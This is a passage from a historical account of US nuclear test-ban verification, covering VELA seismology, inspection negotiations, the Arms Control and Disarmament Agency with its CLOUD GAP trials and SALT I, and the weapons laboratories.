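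Each station's clock was accurate to one part in ten million, an error of less than a hundredth of a second a day. The equipment added a pulse of known size at the beginning and end of each record, so seismologists could work out exactly how the instrument had responded. The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* notes that no network had widely achieved this before. The stations recorded on photographic paper, and an office in Washington copied the records onto microfilm for researchers in the United States and abroad.

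The Survey originally set up 123 stations, mostly at institutions with an interest in seismology. By 1967 Project VELA had contributed about $9 million to the network, American institutions more than $2.7 million, and foreign institutions perhaps more than $6.5 million. VELA's contribution was less than a twentieth of what the U.S. government spent on seismology in those years. The stations covered most of the non-communist world, so the network could record Soviet tests only from outside the Soviet Union.

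During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located grew three- to fivefold. The network also made first motion a more reliable guide, at least for earthquakes large enough to give clear signals. Seismologists use the pattern of upward and downward first movements to work out how a fault slipped, and inconsistencies in those results fell from about 20% to less than 1%. New earthquake maps showed that earthquakes cluster in narrow belts around large, stable areas. This pattern became part of the main evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates.

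### Arrays, boreholes and test explosions

A seismic array is a group of seismometers placed close together. A distant event produces nearly the same signal at each one, while much of the noise differs, so adding the records makes the signal stand out. If the noise at each seismometer were independent, ten times as many instruments would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. But neighbouring instruments share some of their noise. The Berkner panel estimated that k times as many instruments would improve the ratio by a factor of between k^0.2 and k^0.4, which is about 1.6 to 2.5 for a tenfold increase.

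ARPA planned seven arrays in the United States on the pattern the 1958 experts had recommended. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 2,000 miles away. Its operators thought this was equivalent to 1 kt, but they did not expect reliable identification below about 5 kt. Boreholes worked nearly as well as the panel had hoped, improving the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. Seismometers on the ocean floor also gave useful data. Later in the decade ARPA built much larger arrays, including one in Norway.

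The test explosions caused more trouble. The chemical explosions went ahead, but the Soviets objected that the Americans could use the nuclear ones to develop weapons. Their concern had some basis, because the Defense Department planned to add equipment for studying the effects of weapons to these supposedly seismic experiments. In March 1961 the Kennedy administration offered to seek a law that would let Soviet experts examine the inside of the devices. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, and ARPA postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely.

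From the autumn of 1958 until September 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union both observed a moratorium on nuclear tests. Negotiators most needed better data on underground explosions during those years, but for most of that time the only explosions available to scientists were chemical.

### GNOME

On 10 December 1961 the United States fired GNOME, a 3 kt explosion in a salt dome in New Mexico. All its earlier underground tests had been in tuff, and chemical explosions in Project COWBOY had suggested that salt would produce a seismic signal about two and a half times smaller than tuff would. If amplitude rises in proportion to yield, GNOME's signal should have been about a quarter as strong as that of LOGAN, the 5 kt test of 1958. Instead, it was significantly stronger than LOGAN's, and stations in Japan and Sweden picked it up.

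This was the first clear sign to the Americans that the relation between yield and magnitude could vary greatly between regions. The rock around the bomb affects how much of the energy turns into seismic waves, and the rock along their path determines how quickly they weaken. A formula fitted to explosions in Nevada could therefore be badly wrong for a site in Kazakhstan.

The strong signals were good news for monitoring, but the estimated location was poor because waves travelled through the crust at different speeds in different regions and the analysts' calculations did not allow for this. In 1960 the Soviets had proposed letting inspectors visit an area of 200 square kilometres around the estimated location, a circle with a radius of about 8 kilometres. GNOME would have been outside it. The calculated depth was about 130 kilometres, although the bomb had been only some 350 metres down,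 so anyone using depth to rule out explosions would have classified GNOME as an earthquake.

Seismologists could correct for the speed of the waves once they had recorded an event whose position they knew. This was easy in New Mexico, but in parts of the Soviet Union where they had no such reference event, they could not be sure their corrections were right. Richards and Zavales say that problems like this led many people to lose confidence in seismic monitoring.

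VELA's researchers found other difficulties. The strength of an explosion's signal varied with direction. A test in loose alluvium, the sediment that fills desert valleys, produced a signal only a seventh as large as one in tuff and a fourteenth as large as one in granite. A tester could hide a much larger bomb in alluvium, though the ground above would probably collapse and leave a crater.

The network also had early successes. Six of the new stations and one in Sweden recorded the first Soviet underground test, on 11 October 1961. Few people outside the field seem to have noticed, and the test did not appear on most lists of Soviet tests until the 1980s. The second took place on 2 February 1962, and the AEC announced it the same day. Supporters of a test ban were delighted. A few months later the new stations also picked up a French test in Algeria, which showed again that they could detect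 explosions of a few tens of kilotons from far away.

### Twenty inspections, or three

In February 1960 the United States proposed about twenty inspections a year. Officials arrived at this number because they wanted to visit about 30% of the events that the monitoring system could not identify, which implies that they expected some 65 of these a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets regarded the number of inspections as a political choice, and by the spring of 1961 they were offering three.

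The two governments also disagreed over how many control posts to put on Soviet territory. In May 1960 Washington proposed 21, and Moscow replied with 15. Two days before the American proposal, Herter, by then secretary of state, was horrified to learn of a Defense Department study that put the cost of the 21 posts at $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate included large airfields and hired icebreakers, and within weeks the U.S. government declared the study invalid.

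Project VELA then lowered the estimates of how many shallow earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union each year, from 100 to 40 for those above magnitude 4.75 and from 600 to 170 for those above magnitude 4. Identification also improved, and by August 1962 American officials expected only about 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75.

The Americans also lowered their demand. When they presented new treaty drafts that month, they said only that they would want fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 they had proposed. After the Cuban missile crisis in October, Arthur Dean told the Soviets that the United States might accept eight to ten, along with eight to ten control posts run by the Soviets. Kennedy repeated the figure of eight to ten inspections in letters to Khrushchev, who would accept two or three.

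VELA's results made it easier for Washington to demand fewer inspections, but they do not explain why it stopped at eight. Inspecting thirty per cent of 10 to 15 events would have meant three to five visits, close to what Khrushchev offered. Eight to ten visits would have covered more than half of the events, and possibly all of them. The comparison is imperfect because Washington had meanwhile abandoned the magnitude 4.75 threshold, and a complete ban would also have covered smaller events, which were much more numerous. Still, nobody seems to have based the figure of eight on a new calculation of how many visits would deter cheating, and Congress was already suspicious of the concessions.

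In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings between scientists from East and West, suggested sealed automatic stations as a substitute for some of the control posts. These "black boxes", as they were called, resembled the unmanned stations in the Berkner panel's plan. The Soviet government offered to let foreigners help install them. It hoped the boxes would replace inspections altogether, which the West refused to accept. Officials from both countries exchanged data on the seismic noise at possible sites, and the Americans thought as few as seven boxes in the Soviet Union might be enough. The Soviets would agree to only three, and the talks ended on 31 January 1963.

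The same day, Teller told a group of Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to a moratorium without policing. At hearings in March, Romney said the proposed system would detect most tests down to 1 kt in granite and 2 to 6 kt in tuff, but only down to 20 kt in alluvium. Even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow, a complete ban would probably not have won the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate.

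### Comparing two magnitudes

While governments argued over how many unidentified events to inspect, seismologists were working out how to identify nearly all of them. An explosion occurs in a small space and is over almost at once. A typical shallow earthquake with P-waves of similar size involves slip along a longer fault over a longer time, and it puts much more of its energy into slow surface waves. The body-wave magnitude, mb, is measured from waves with a period of about one second, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from waves with a period of about twenty seconds. If an event's Ms is low relative to its mb, it was probably an explosion.

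The Berkner panel reported in January 1959 that scientists at Lamont had compared two kinds of surface wave: Love waves, which shake the ground from side to side, and Rayleigh waves, which roll through it. The ratio between them would let a single station within 3,500 kilometres identify about 10% of events as earthquakes. But the panel had only a small sample, and the instruments were not designed for this purpose. The panel described the upper limit of a related method as "open".

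Another early test used shear waves. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had specialised in quarry blasts, noticed that nuclear explosions often produced a strong P-wave with no shear wave after it. In earthquakes, the shear wave is usually stronger than the P-wave. But his "lonesome P" test was unreliable because many explosions did produce shear waves.

James Brune, Espinosa and Oliver had more success with surface waves. According to Richards and Zavales, the three compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions, matching events that had short-period waves of the same size. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion. The team could not have done this study in 1959, when there had been only a handful of underground nuclear explosions.

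The clearest single example is LONGSHOT, an underground nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands in 1965. Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy measured its surface-wave magnitude and compared it with what an earthquake would have produced:

Ms expected for an earthquake with the same mb: about 6.1

Ms measured for LONGSHOT: 3.9

Difference: 2.2

A difference of 2.2 means the surface waves were about 160 times smaller than those of a comparable earthquake. The two seismologists then applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified them as nuclear explosions.

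Most differences were smaller. A study of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, completed in 1971, found that the two groups lay about 0.8 of a unit apart, a factor of just over six. But they stayed separate even below mb 4 and showed no sign of merging at lower magnitudes. The method was limited by whether a station could record the weak surface waves of a small explosion.

With the standardized network, seismologists could use the method around the world down to about mb 4.5. Lynn Sykes and colleagues found that 90% of events of that size or larger could be identified as earthquakes simply because they were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. Comparing Ms with mb then identified the remaining 10%.

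The method also supplied what the Soviets had asked for in 1959, a positive sign of an explosion that could justify an inspection. A surface wave far too small for its P-wave is much stronger evidence of an explosion than an upward first motion. If both sides had known this then, they might have had far fewer events to argue about.

### Too late for Moscow

Brune and his co-authors published their comparison on 1 June 1963. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, began talks in Moscow on 15 July and had a finished treaty ten days later. Frank Press was the only seismologist in his delegation. The Americans tried to arrange for Press to meet Soviet seismologists, but their hosts said they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. After a few days Harriman gave up on a complete ban and settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests and had no provisions for verification.

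Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They think the standardized network, with some additional stations for Eurasia, would have been adequate for the magnitude 4.75 threshold. They estimate that the Geneva network, which nobody built, would have done even better.

It is hard to say whether a few more years would have produced a complete ban. With the Ms:mb method, Kennedy could have defended far fewer inspections. But the method did not rule out decoupling, and many of the senators whose votes he needed distrusted any agreement with Moscow. The weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the limited treaty only on condition that the country kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. The Joint Chiefs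 also wanted better monitoring, which gave the government a reason to keep funding VELA after the treaty. The hundreds of tests that followed gave seismologists the data they had lacked during the negotiations for a complete ban.

### What the money did to seismology

Barth later called the change in seismology during these years "the transformation of a discipline". Oliver, who had helped write the Berkner report, worked at one of the main centres for the research it recommended. The government got a method for identifying explosions, and seismologists got instruments and data they could use for their own research.

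But the research depended on a defence agency's priorities. In 1967 the standardized network was running well on less than $1 million a year when the Defense Department began to withdraw its support. The civilian agency in charge did not get enough money to replace that support. The National Science Foundation and some host institutions helped, but could not cover all the maintenance. By the mid-1970s three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit, and the quality of the records was starting to decline. A National Academies panel estimated that $860,000 a year would fix this. The Interior Department removed the request from one budget, and the White House budget office removed it from the next.

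ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, partly because the agency had finished building its most expensive arrays. But the budget was at its lowest in the late 1970s, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were again negotiating a complete test ban. Universities fared better. The National Research Council puts their share at about $6 million a year until 1983, which would have been three-quarters of the 1979 budget. After that, ARPA spent a growing share of the money on regional arrays and computer facilities.

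There is weak evidence that the sponsors let scientists criticise them. Richards and Zavales strongly criticise Romney's 1959 testimony in a paper that acknowledges more than twenty years of support from ARPA and the Air Force, but the testimony was 37 years old by then. The delay in releasing the Nevada results is evidence against this. The results suggested that seismologists could identify explosions well below the size the negotiators had argued about, but they came out several years after a contractor completed the study in 1971. Richards and Zavales do not explain the delay.

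Jih (2024), in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*, credits ARPA and other Defense Department bodies with the technical basis for every American test ban negotiation since VELA began. In 1994 the Defense Department transferred responsibility for applied seismological research to the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories. The Energy Department was supposed to keep supporting outside researchers too, but by 1997 it had almost eliminated their funding and was spending $69.6 million a year on test ban monitoring at four national laboratories.

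## The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961 to 1999

During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy complained that the government had fewer than a hundred people working on disarmament. Eisenhower responded that autumn by setting up a Disarmament Administration inside the State Department. One of its first officials was Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist whom the department moved there against his wishes. He recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that it started with 40 or 50 people. In September 1961 Congress replaced the Disarmament Administration with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA).

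Sonnenfeldt recalls that some members of Congress thought disarmament was "kooky". They had the words "Arms Control" added to the agency's name and wanted an advisory committee to monitor its staff. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, warned Congress that the agency might become "a Mecca for a wide variety of screwballs", according to *ACDA*, an essay by Krepon, who worked at the agency in the late 1970s. Kennedy tried to reassure the sceptics by choosing a Republican, the former industrialist William Foster, as the first director. Lovett joined the advisory committee.

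### What the law gave the agency

The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) made the agency's director the "principal adviser" on arms control to both the secretary of state and the president. It also gave him the main responsibility for arms control within the government, but he had to carry it out, and negotiate with other countries, "under the direction of the Secretary of State". If he disagreed with another agency on a major question, the president could arrange to hear his side.

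The agency's director had broad powers to research methods of detecting and identifying nuclear tests, inspection of all kinds of weapons, foreign military budgets, the economic effects of disarmament and the training of inspectors. He could plan inspection systems and, if Congress authorised it, run them. He needed a treaty or a further act of Congress to commit the United States to giving up any weapons.

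The law was weaker on access to information. ACDA could use another agency's staff or facilities only if that agency consented. The AEC was allowed but not required to show its weapons data to ACDA's employees and contractors, each of whom first had to pass a full background investigation.

ACDA stayed small. It usually had 200 to 300 people, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*. *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* (Goodby and Koplow, 2021) puts the number at around 200. ACDA's annual budget in 1995 was $61.2 million, according to *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Tierney, 1995). Even without adjusting for inflation, that was less than the annual rate of government spending on VELA Uniform in fiscal year 1961.

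### Two draft treaties

The new agency took most of the test ban's supporters from the State Department and recruited the scientists the department had lacked. In the summer of 1962 it drafted two treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning them everywhere except underground. Alan Neidle, an ACDA lawyer, wrote most of the second, limited treaty. On 4 July Goodby, then on ACDA's staff, gave an early version to a British diplomat, who sent it to London the same day. The British thought the Soviets would accept a limited treaty only if it was very simple.

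Both texts went to the Committee of Principals, where the heads of the agencies concerned settled their differences. The committee spent most of its time on the inspection procedures in the complete ban and approved the limited treaty without much discussion. On 27 August the American and British delegations presented both drafts in Geneva. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that they preferred a complete ban but would accept either. The Soviets rejected both immediately.

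Offering the complete and limited bans together was a negotiating tactic. The British in particular argued that nobody would take a limited ban seriously unless the public and the Soviets could see that a complete ban was possible. So ACDA's scientists put most of their effort into the complete ban, which failed. The limited ban required little work from them because the CIA believed the United States could already monitor it satisfactorily.

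After the talks on inspections collapsed in January 1963, the limited draft might never have been used. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was more interested in a declaration by the nuclear powers that they would not spread nuclear weapons. His chief adviser on the Soviet Union, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev was too busy quarrelling with China to negotiate seriously about tests. On 16 March Macmillan wrote to Kennedy proposing a new approach at the highest level. Kennedy's reply followed Thompson's advice, and the British ambassador found it disappointing.

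Macmillan wrote again on 3 April and enclosed a draft letter to Khrushchev. A week later ACDA sent the White House its own version, written by Goodby, which played down the idea of a summit and kept the test ban separate from the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy telephoned Macmillan on 11 April and used parts of ACDA's draft to propose changes. The final letter gave Rusk's declaration equal standing with the test ban, against ACDA's wishes, but it offered to send envoys to Moscow to discuss a ban. Khrushchev accepted on 8 May.

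In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Foster had twice recommended such a step the year before. On 2 July, Khrushchev said for the first time that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests, without a moratorium on them. The treaty Averell Harriman negotiated in Moscow later that month was based on the text of August 1962.

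### Would the treaty have slipped without ACDA?

Goodby argues that without ACDA the key decisions would probably have waited for Kennedy's second term, because every older agency contained people whose priorities would at least have delayed the talks. He is describing his own work, so his claim should be treated with some caution. He says the same about Macmillan, and the dates support that claim better. Macmillan's two letters reopened the question and his ambassador suggested the telephone call, while ACDA's draft arrived when Kennedy was already reconsidering.

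The Limited Test Ban Treaty also had causes that had little to do with ACDA. Goodby reports that most people regard the Cuban missile crisis as the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a ban. Soviet scientists were also pressing him to agree, and his break with China may have encouraged him. The AEC and Eisenhower had both favoured a limited treaty in the 1950s, before ACDA existed. ACDA drafted a simple text in one summer, so another office could presumably have done it too.

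The better argument for ACDA is that it had already obtained agreement inside the government. In August 1962 the Joint Chiefs supported the limited treaty. By July 1963 each of them had decided that it was not in the national interest, and at a National Security Council meeting six days before the Moscow talks, their chairman asked for a new review. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed this, and Rusk said the time for a review had passed. Refusing the Chiefs would have been harder if they had been seeing the text for the first time. ACDA probably saved the negotiators from another round of bargaining in Washington, which could have taken much longer than the drafting.

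Having a draft text ready did not help with underground tests. In December 1964 ACDA again wanted to pursue a complete test ban, relying partly on expected improvements in seismology. The Joint Chiefs replied that they did not oppose a "truly effective" ban. But according to ACDA's history of the Johnson years, they objected to relying on "prospective" methods and wanted Washington to keep insisting on inspections until the new methods were "in being and proven". To answer them, ACDA needed evidence about what inspectors and instruments could do.

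### Research with other agencies' data

ACDA did much of its research through contracts. It often hired companies that already worked for the Defense Department, because they had the data and collecting it again would have cost too much. *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, the agency's internal history of 1963 to 1969, mentions many delays in getting information under this arrangement, one longer than two years. When ACDA's economists wanted to calculate for themselves how much money different arms limits would save, the Defense Department gave them summaries but refused to share detailed information on American weapons.

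Relations improved at the working level, and according to the history, support from the intelligence agencies was outstanding. But ACDA could not fulfil its legal duty to coordinate arms control research across the government. The Defense Department labelled relatively few of its studies "arms control", so ACDA often did not hear about the others.

The early contracts dealt mostly with general and complete disarmament, which was the official goal of both superpowers, though neither seriously expected to reach it soon. By the end of 1963 the agency could see that negotiations would proceed one limited measure at a time, so it had to redirect its research. It began trying to write a formal statement of objectives early in 1964, but took more than a year just to set up a committee to do it.

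Some of the work contributed to international rules. Johns Hopkins University studied how international organisations might verify arms control agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, used parts of the study to draft procedures for plants that process nuclear fuel chemically, and its board adopted them in September 1966. Senator William Fulbright used a sentence from the summary of another study, on Soviet law by the University of Wisconsin, to suggest that it was a waste of money. When the author protested, Fulbright replied that he did not have time to read the 386-page report and so could not say whether he had been unfair.

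ACDA also changed its approach to verification. In its first studies, it assumed that an inspection system had to be self-sufficient, as if the United States had no satellites or other means of monitoring of its own. The resulting designs needed so many inspectors with so much access that no government seemed likely to accept them. In later studies, ACDA assumed that the parties would rely more on what they could see from outside. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense who later became ACDA's director, said in October 1967 that limits on long-range missiles might require this.

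### Project CLOUD GAP

One of Foster's first acts was to lead a study of inspection with officials from the Defense Department, the AEC, the CIA and the White House science office. They thought existing technology could support an agreement, but the State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* shows that they were struck by "the gap in our knowledge" of what that technology could do. They recommended experiments, and in 1962 ACDA and the Defense Department set up Project CLOUD GAP to run them, using American bases and factories in place of Soviet ones.

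| Date | Place | What the inspectors tried to check |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 to March 1964 | Fort Hood, Texas | the number of armoured vehicles on a base |
| April to May 1964 | cities, airfields and a mock border | a large, open movement of troops and equipment |
| September 1964 to March 1965 | four missile factories | production and shipment of missiles |
| May to June 1966 | five Army bases | the size of ground forces |
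| by 1967 | sixteen airfields | the size of air forces |
| January to May 1967 | Arizona and Nevada | signs of an underground nuclear test |
| June to October 1967 | four AEC plants | the destruction of nuclear weapons |
| June to September 1968 | southern England | ground and air forces in one region |

The trial designs became more elaborate with experience. At Fort Hood, teams of four counted vehicles and had considerable freedom to move about, mainly so that the project could learn how to run a trial. At the missile factories, the organisers varied how often the inspectors came, from continuously to once a month, and whether they could enter the plant or only watch from its perimeter. The staff also tried to cheat. In the 1967 test in Arizona and Nevada, inspectors searched from the ground and the air and sampled gas from the soil for radioactivity. Kennedy and Khrushchev had argued over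 this kind of inspection in 1963.

The English trial, First Look, was a joint exercise with the British. In *Eagle eyes look for illegal arms*, a newspaper report from the scene, Horeb (1968) described a trial area of 2,000 square miles. Horeb also reported an early conclusion that small teams with cameras, binoculars and infrared detectors could carry out the inspections if analysts studied their data. A minister told Parliament that observers came from allied governments and from countries in the Geneva disarmament talks (Hansard, 1968). Most of the American reports on the other trials were secret or confidential, so they could do little to persuade foreign negotiators.

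### Forty weapons and thirty-two fakes

In the 1960s the United States repeatedly offered to move weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviets objected that this was not disarmament, so in September 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that both countries destroy nuclear weapons to obtain the material. The United States would give up 60,000 kg of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 40,000 kg. Nobody had yet tested whether a country could prove it was destroying real weapons without revealing how they worked.

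CLOUD GAP tried it in the summer of 1967 at the AEC plants that normally dismantled old weapons. ACDA's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how the organisers mixed 40 weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes made from training weapons and conventional munitions. American officers with experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry played the foreign inspectors. They worked in teams of two or four at four levels of access. At the lowest level, they could only look at the weapons from outside and examine the material that came out at the end. At the highest, they could also study X-rays of the weapons. AEC specialists watched everything and listed each piece of classified information an inspector could have picked up.

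With the lowest access, 49% of the inspectors' judgments about whether a weapon was real were correct. Calling every weapon real would have been correct 56% of the time. With the highest access, the inspectors were right 81% of the time. Larger teams did hardly any better than small ones. But the number of classified items revealed rose with access, from 34 at the lowest level to 41, 60 and then 112 at the highest. The inspectors noticed only about half of these items.

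In the second part of the trial, inspectors analysed uranium and plutonium samples in the plants' own laboratories, where technicians sometimes switched the material or altered the equipment. The technicians did this in 187 of 504 operations, and the inspectors caught seven cases, most of them because a machine broke down or a technician made a mistake. A final team of three professional laboratory scientists caught none. The report concluded that a host could make the uranium-235 content of a sample look up to 5% higher than it was, although skilled analysts would probably notice a bigger deception.

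Two smaller findings would have worried both sides. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that the staff had supposedly cleaned, and analyzing it revealed classified information. The inspectors also could not match the weight of the weapons that went in to the weight of the parts that came out. In one batch the two differed by 3%, partly because the plants used inaccurate scales and kept their records differently.

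The report recommended a special facility with masked parts and blended materials if the main aim was to protect secrets. If the aim was to be reasonably sure that the weapons were real, inspectors needed complete access to the whole process. In either case, inspectors had to control the laboratory where they tested the samples. The percentages would not carry over to another system because they depended on old weapons, existing plants and inspectors with ten days of training. But other systems would probably face the same conflict between secrecy and proof, because the evidence that identifies a weapon as real also reveals something about its design.

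*Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) memorandum to its commissioners, reports that AEC staff had thought the trial would be "of doubtful value". The AEC had secrets to protect and plants to run. The trial was still useful because it showed that Goldberg's original proposal would have revealed weapon designs and left inspectors uncertain. If Moscow had accepted the proposal in 1965, Washington would have discovered these problems during the negotiations.

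In September 1967, while the trial was still under way, Congress ended the partnership by making the Defense Department withdraw from CLOUD GAP. ACDA kept the programme as its own division but had to reimburse the department for everything it used, including soldiers' pay. ACDA started work on a computer model that would let it vary inspection conditions without sending anyone into the field.

### SALT I

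The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, were the first negotiations to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Gerard Smith, Foster's successor at ACDA, led the American delegation. In Washington, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, controlled the preparations through the Verification Panel, a committee he chaired. Smith sat on it with senior officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA. The panel studied how well the United States could monitor possible limits on each type of weapon, and so also shaped which limits the government considered.

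ACDA paid the CIA for analyses of foreign missiles. It could question the reasoning, but without satellites or radars of its own, it had no independent observations to check the results against. It did have several years of studies on what different limits would require. In 1968 it combined many small contracts into two large ones, one on offensive weapons, including missiles that carried several warheads for separate targets, and one on defences against missiles. ACDA's own staff had studied how the two were connected, since more defences on one side gave the other a reason to add warheads.

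The two agreements of May 1972 set limits that each country could check from outside the other's territory. One limited missile defences to two sites in each country, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The other stopped the construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, note that both relied entirely on national technical means, with a joint commission to discuss doubts about compliance. Satellites could photograph missile silos under construction, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads.

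ACDA had warned about multiple warheads, but Krepon writes that the warnings mainly annoyed Nixon and Kissinger. Kissinger assigned analysis to the government's experts while he bargained privately with the Soviets, and Smith often did not know what Kissinger had offered. Goodby and Koplow credit the agency with technical advice and with leading the delegation in Geneva. Both accounts can be right, because ACDA helped work out and negotiate the terms, but its director, who was by law the president's principal adviser on arms control, had less influence over the final bargain than Kissinger, who had no such legal position.

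### Cuts, sceptics and a merger

Smith's agency defended the agreements in public and took much of the blame for their gaps. The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986) reported that after Nixon's re-election in 1972, the administration dismissed 20% of the agency's employees and cut its budget by a third. Nixon considered the agency disloyal. The new director, Fred Iklé, was sceptical of arms control and brought in analysts who shared his views. The staff was now divided between supporters and opponents of strategic arms control.

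Carter chose Paul Warnke to run ACDA and negotiate a second SALT treaty. Hard-liners attacked him so fiercely that he resigned in late 1978 to avoid becoming the issue when the Senate debated the treaty. Under Reagan the agency usually sided with the Pentagon against the State Department. Smith said in 1986 that the agency's influence over the previous four years had been "nil, maybe negative". Kenneth Adelman, then the director, answered that arms agreements did not guarantee peace and that the administration had got the Soviets to discuss real reductions.

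The agency also had trouble managing itself. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Stronger Actions Needed to Improve Personnel Management* (1990) that it had not done the full review of its positions and staffing that inspectors had called for a year earlier. In December 1992 the State Department's inspector general concluded that ACDA had lost ground to other agencies. The experts his office interviewed disagreed about what ACDA should do and even whether it should exist.

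In February 1995, Vice President Al Gore rejected a merger of ACDA with the State Department, but that decision did not last long. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ACDA had helped to negotiate. According to Krepon, Helms agreed to let the full Senate vote on the convention if the State Department absorbed ACDA. The Clinton administration accepted this condition.

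Goodby chaired the task force that drew up the first plan for the merger, which took effect on 1 April 1999. The notes in the US Code show that Congress kept much of the 1961 law but replaced the director with the secretary of state. The secretary now had to both recommend arms control policy to the president and weigh it against the rest of foreign policy.

### The case for abolition, and the reply

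Tierney, who had been a special assistant at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, argued for closing it. He thought that with the Cold War over and several large treaties signed, too little was left to negotiate to justify a separate agency. He also thought it wrong to pay an agency to promote arms control as the best way of protecting the country when it was one of several. He wanted the State Department to take over negotiations, the Defense Department to carry out existing treaties, and the Energy Department to handle the technical side of nuclear agreements.

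His strongest evidence is the list of treaties from the Reagan and Bush years, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the first two treaties reducing strategic weapons. These treaties came after ACDA's best period, and Reagan had long distrusted arms control. A treaty evidently did not require an independent ACDA.

Goodby and Koplow argue that the large departments always have other priorities. A small agency with a single task can move an idea quickly from an analyst to the director, and it can keep specialists whom the State Department would rotate to other posts. ACDA also borrowed scientists from universities for two years at a time. Krepon, who co-wrote a 1992 study that recommended reviving the agency, says ACDA's critics correctly expected that abolishing it would reduce the influence of arms control on national security decisions.

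Tierney proposed a small bipartisan commission to advise the Senate on whether the government could verify a treaty. It would include some of ACDA's verification experts on its staff and be free from the "institutional biases and pressures" of executive agencies. He and his opponents therefore agreed that somebody outside the departments should judge verification, but disagreed about whether the same body should also argue for treaties.

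ACDA's record partly supports both sides. It was most useful in 1962 and 1963, when the president wanted a treaty and the director could reach him. The law did not stop presidents with other aims from appointing a hostile director or bypassing a friendly one. Throughout its existence, the agency depended on the Pentagon and the CIA for much of its data. Goodby admits that opponents of its mission took control of it at times. He adds that other agencies set up arms control offices partly to compete with it, so some of its expertise survived elsewhere.

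### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The staff who would negotiate a successor had already gone through another reorganisation in July 2025, when the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and laid off more than 1,300 people across the department.

Mayhew and colleagues warn that when negotiations stall, future negotiators may lack the skills to resume them. In their view, a verification system needs technical experts to make sure it works and diplomats to get it accepted. Their centre in Vienna ran a three-day workshop where 25 diplomats, military experts and officials from around the world practised negotiating the verification of nuclear warheads. CLOUD GAP studied the same problem in 1967, and SALT I avoided it by limiting launchers. A workshop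 can introduce people to the problem but cannot replace a permanent staff.

In 2017, Goodby proposed a successor to ACDA, a National Nuclear Threat Reduction Agency whose director would sit on the National Security Council by law. In 2021, he and Koplow suggested a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency that could also cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. They thought the incoming Biden administration might prefer to start with a special assistant to the president, since that would not require an act of Congress.

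Both plans would consider moving into the new agency parts of two much larger organisations, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which manages on-site inspections under nuclear treaties, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American nuclear weapons. This would give the new agency the technical staff and inspectors that ACDA lacked, but Goodby and Koplow concede that it would lose the advantages of being small. ACDA never ran verification systems, although the 1961 law allowed it to, and they think the cost would have overwhelmed its main task. Including the weapons builders creates another difficulty. ACDA's founders wanted a counterweight to the Pentagon, and an agency that also maintained the nuclear arsenal would have its own reasons to resist limits on it.

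## The nuclear weapons laboratories as advisers and instrument builders

Los Alamos and Livermore designed all of the United States' nuclear warheads, and Sandia engineered the other parts of the weapons. When officials wanted to know what the United States would lose under a test ban, they had to ask people whose work depended on testing. The laboratories' directors usually advised against a complete ban. But the laboratories also built satellite sensors to watch for foreign tests and instruments that international inspectors use in nuclear plants.

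### The clean bomb

In 1957, as protests over fallout grew, Teller and Lawrence met Eisenhower to argue against a halt to testing. DeWitt (1983), a Livermore physicist who wanted his laboratory to stop opposing a ban, gives a critical account of the meeting in *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear-weapons test ban*. He writes that the two men warned Eisenhower about secret Soviet tests and said that more American tests would produce a "clean" bomb, one with almost no fallout, within seven years.

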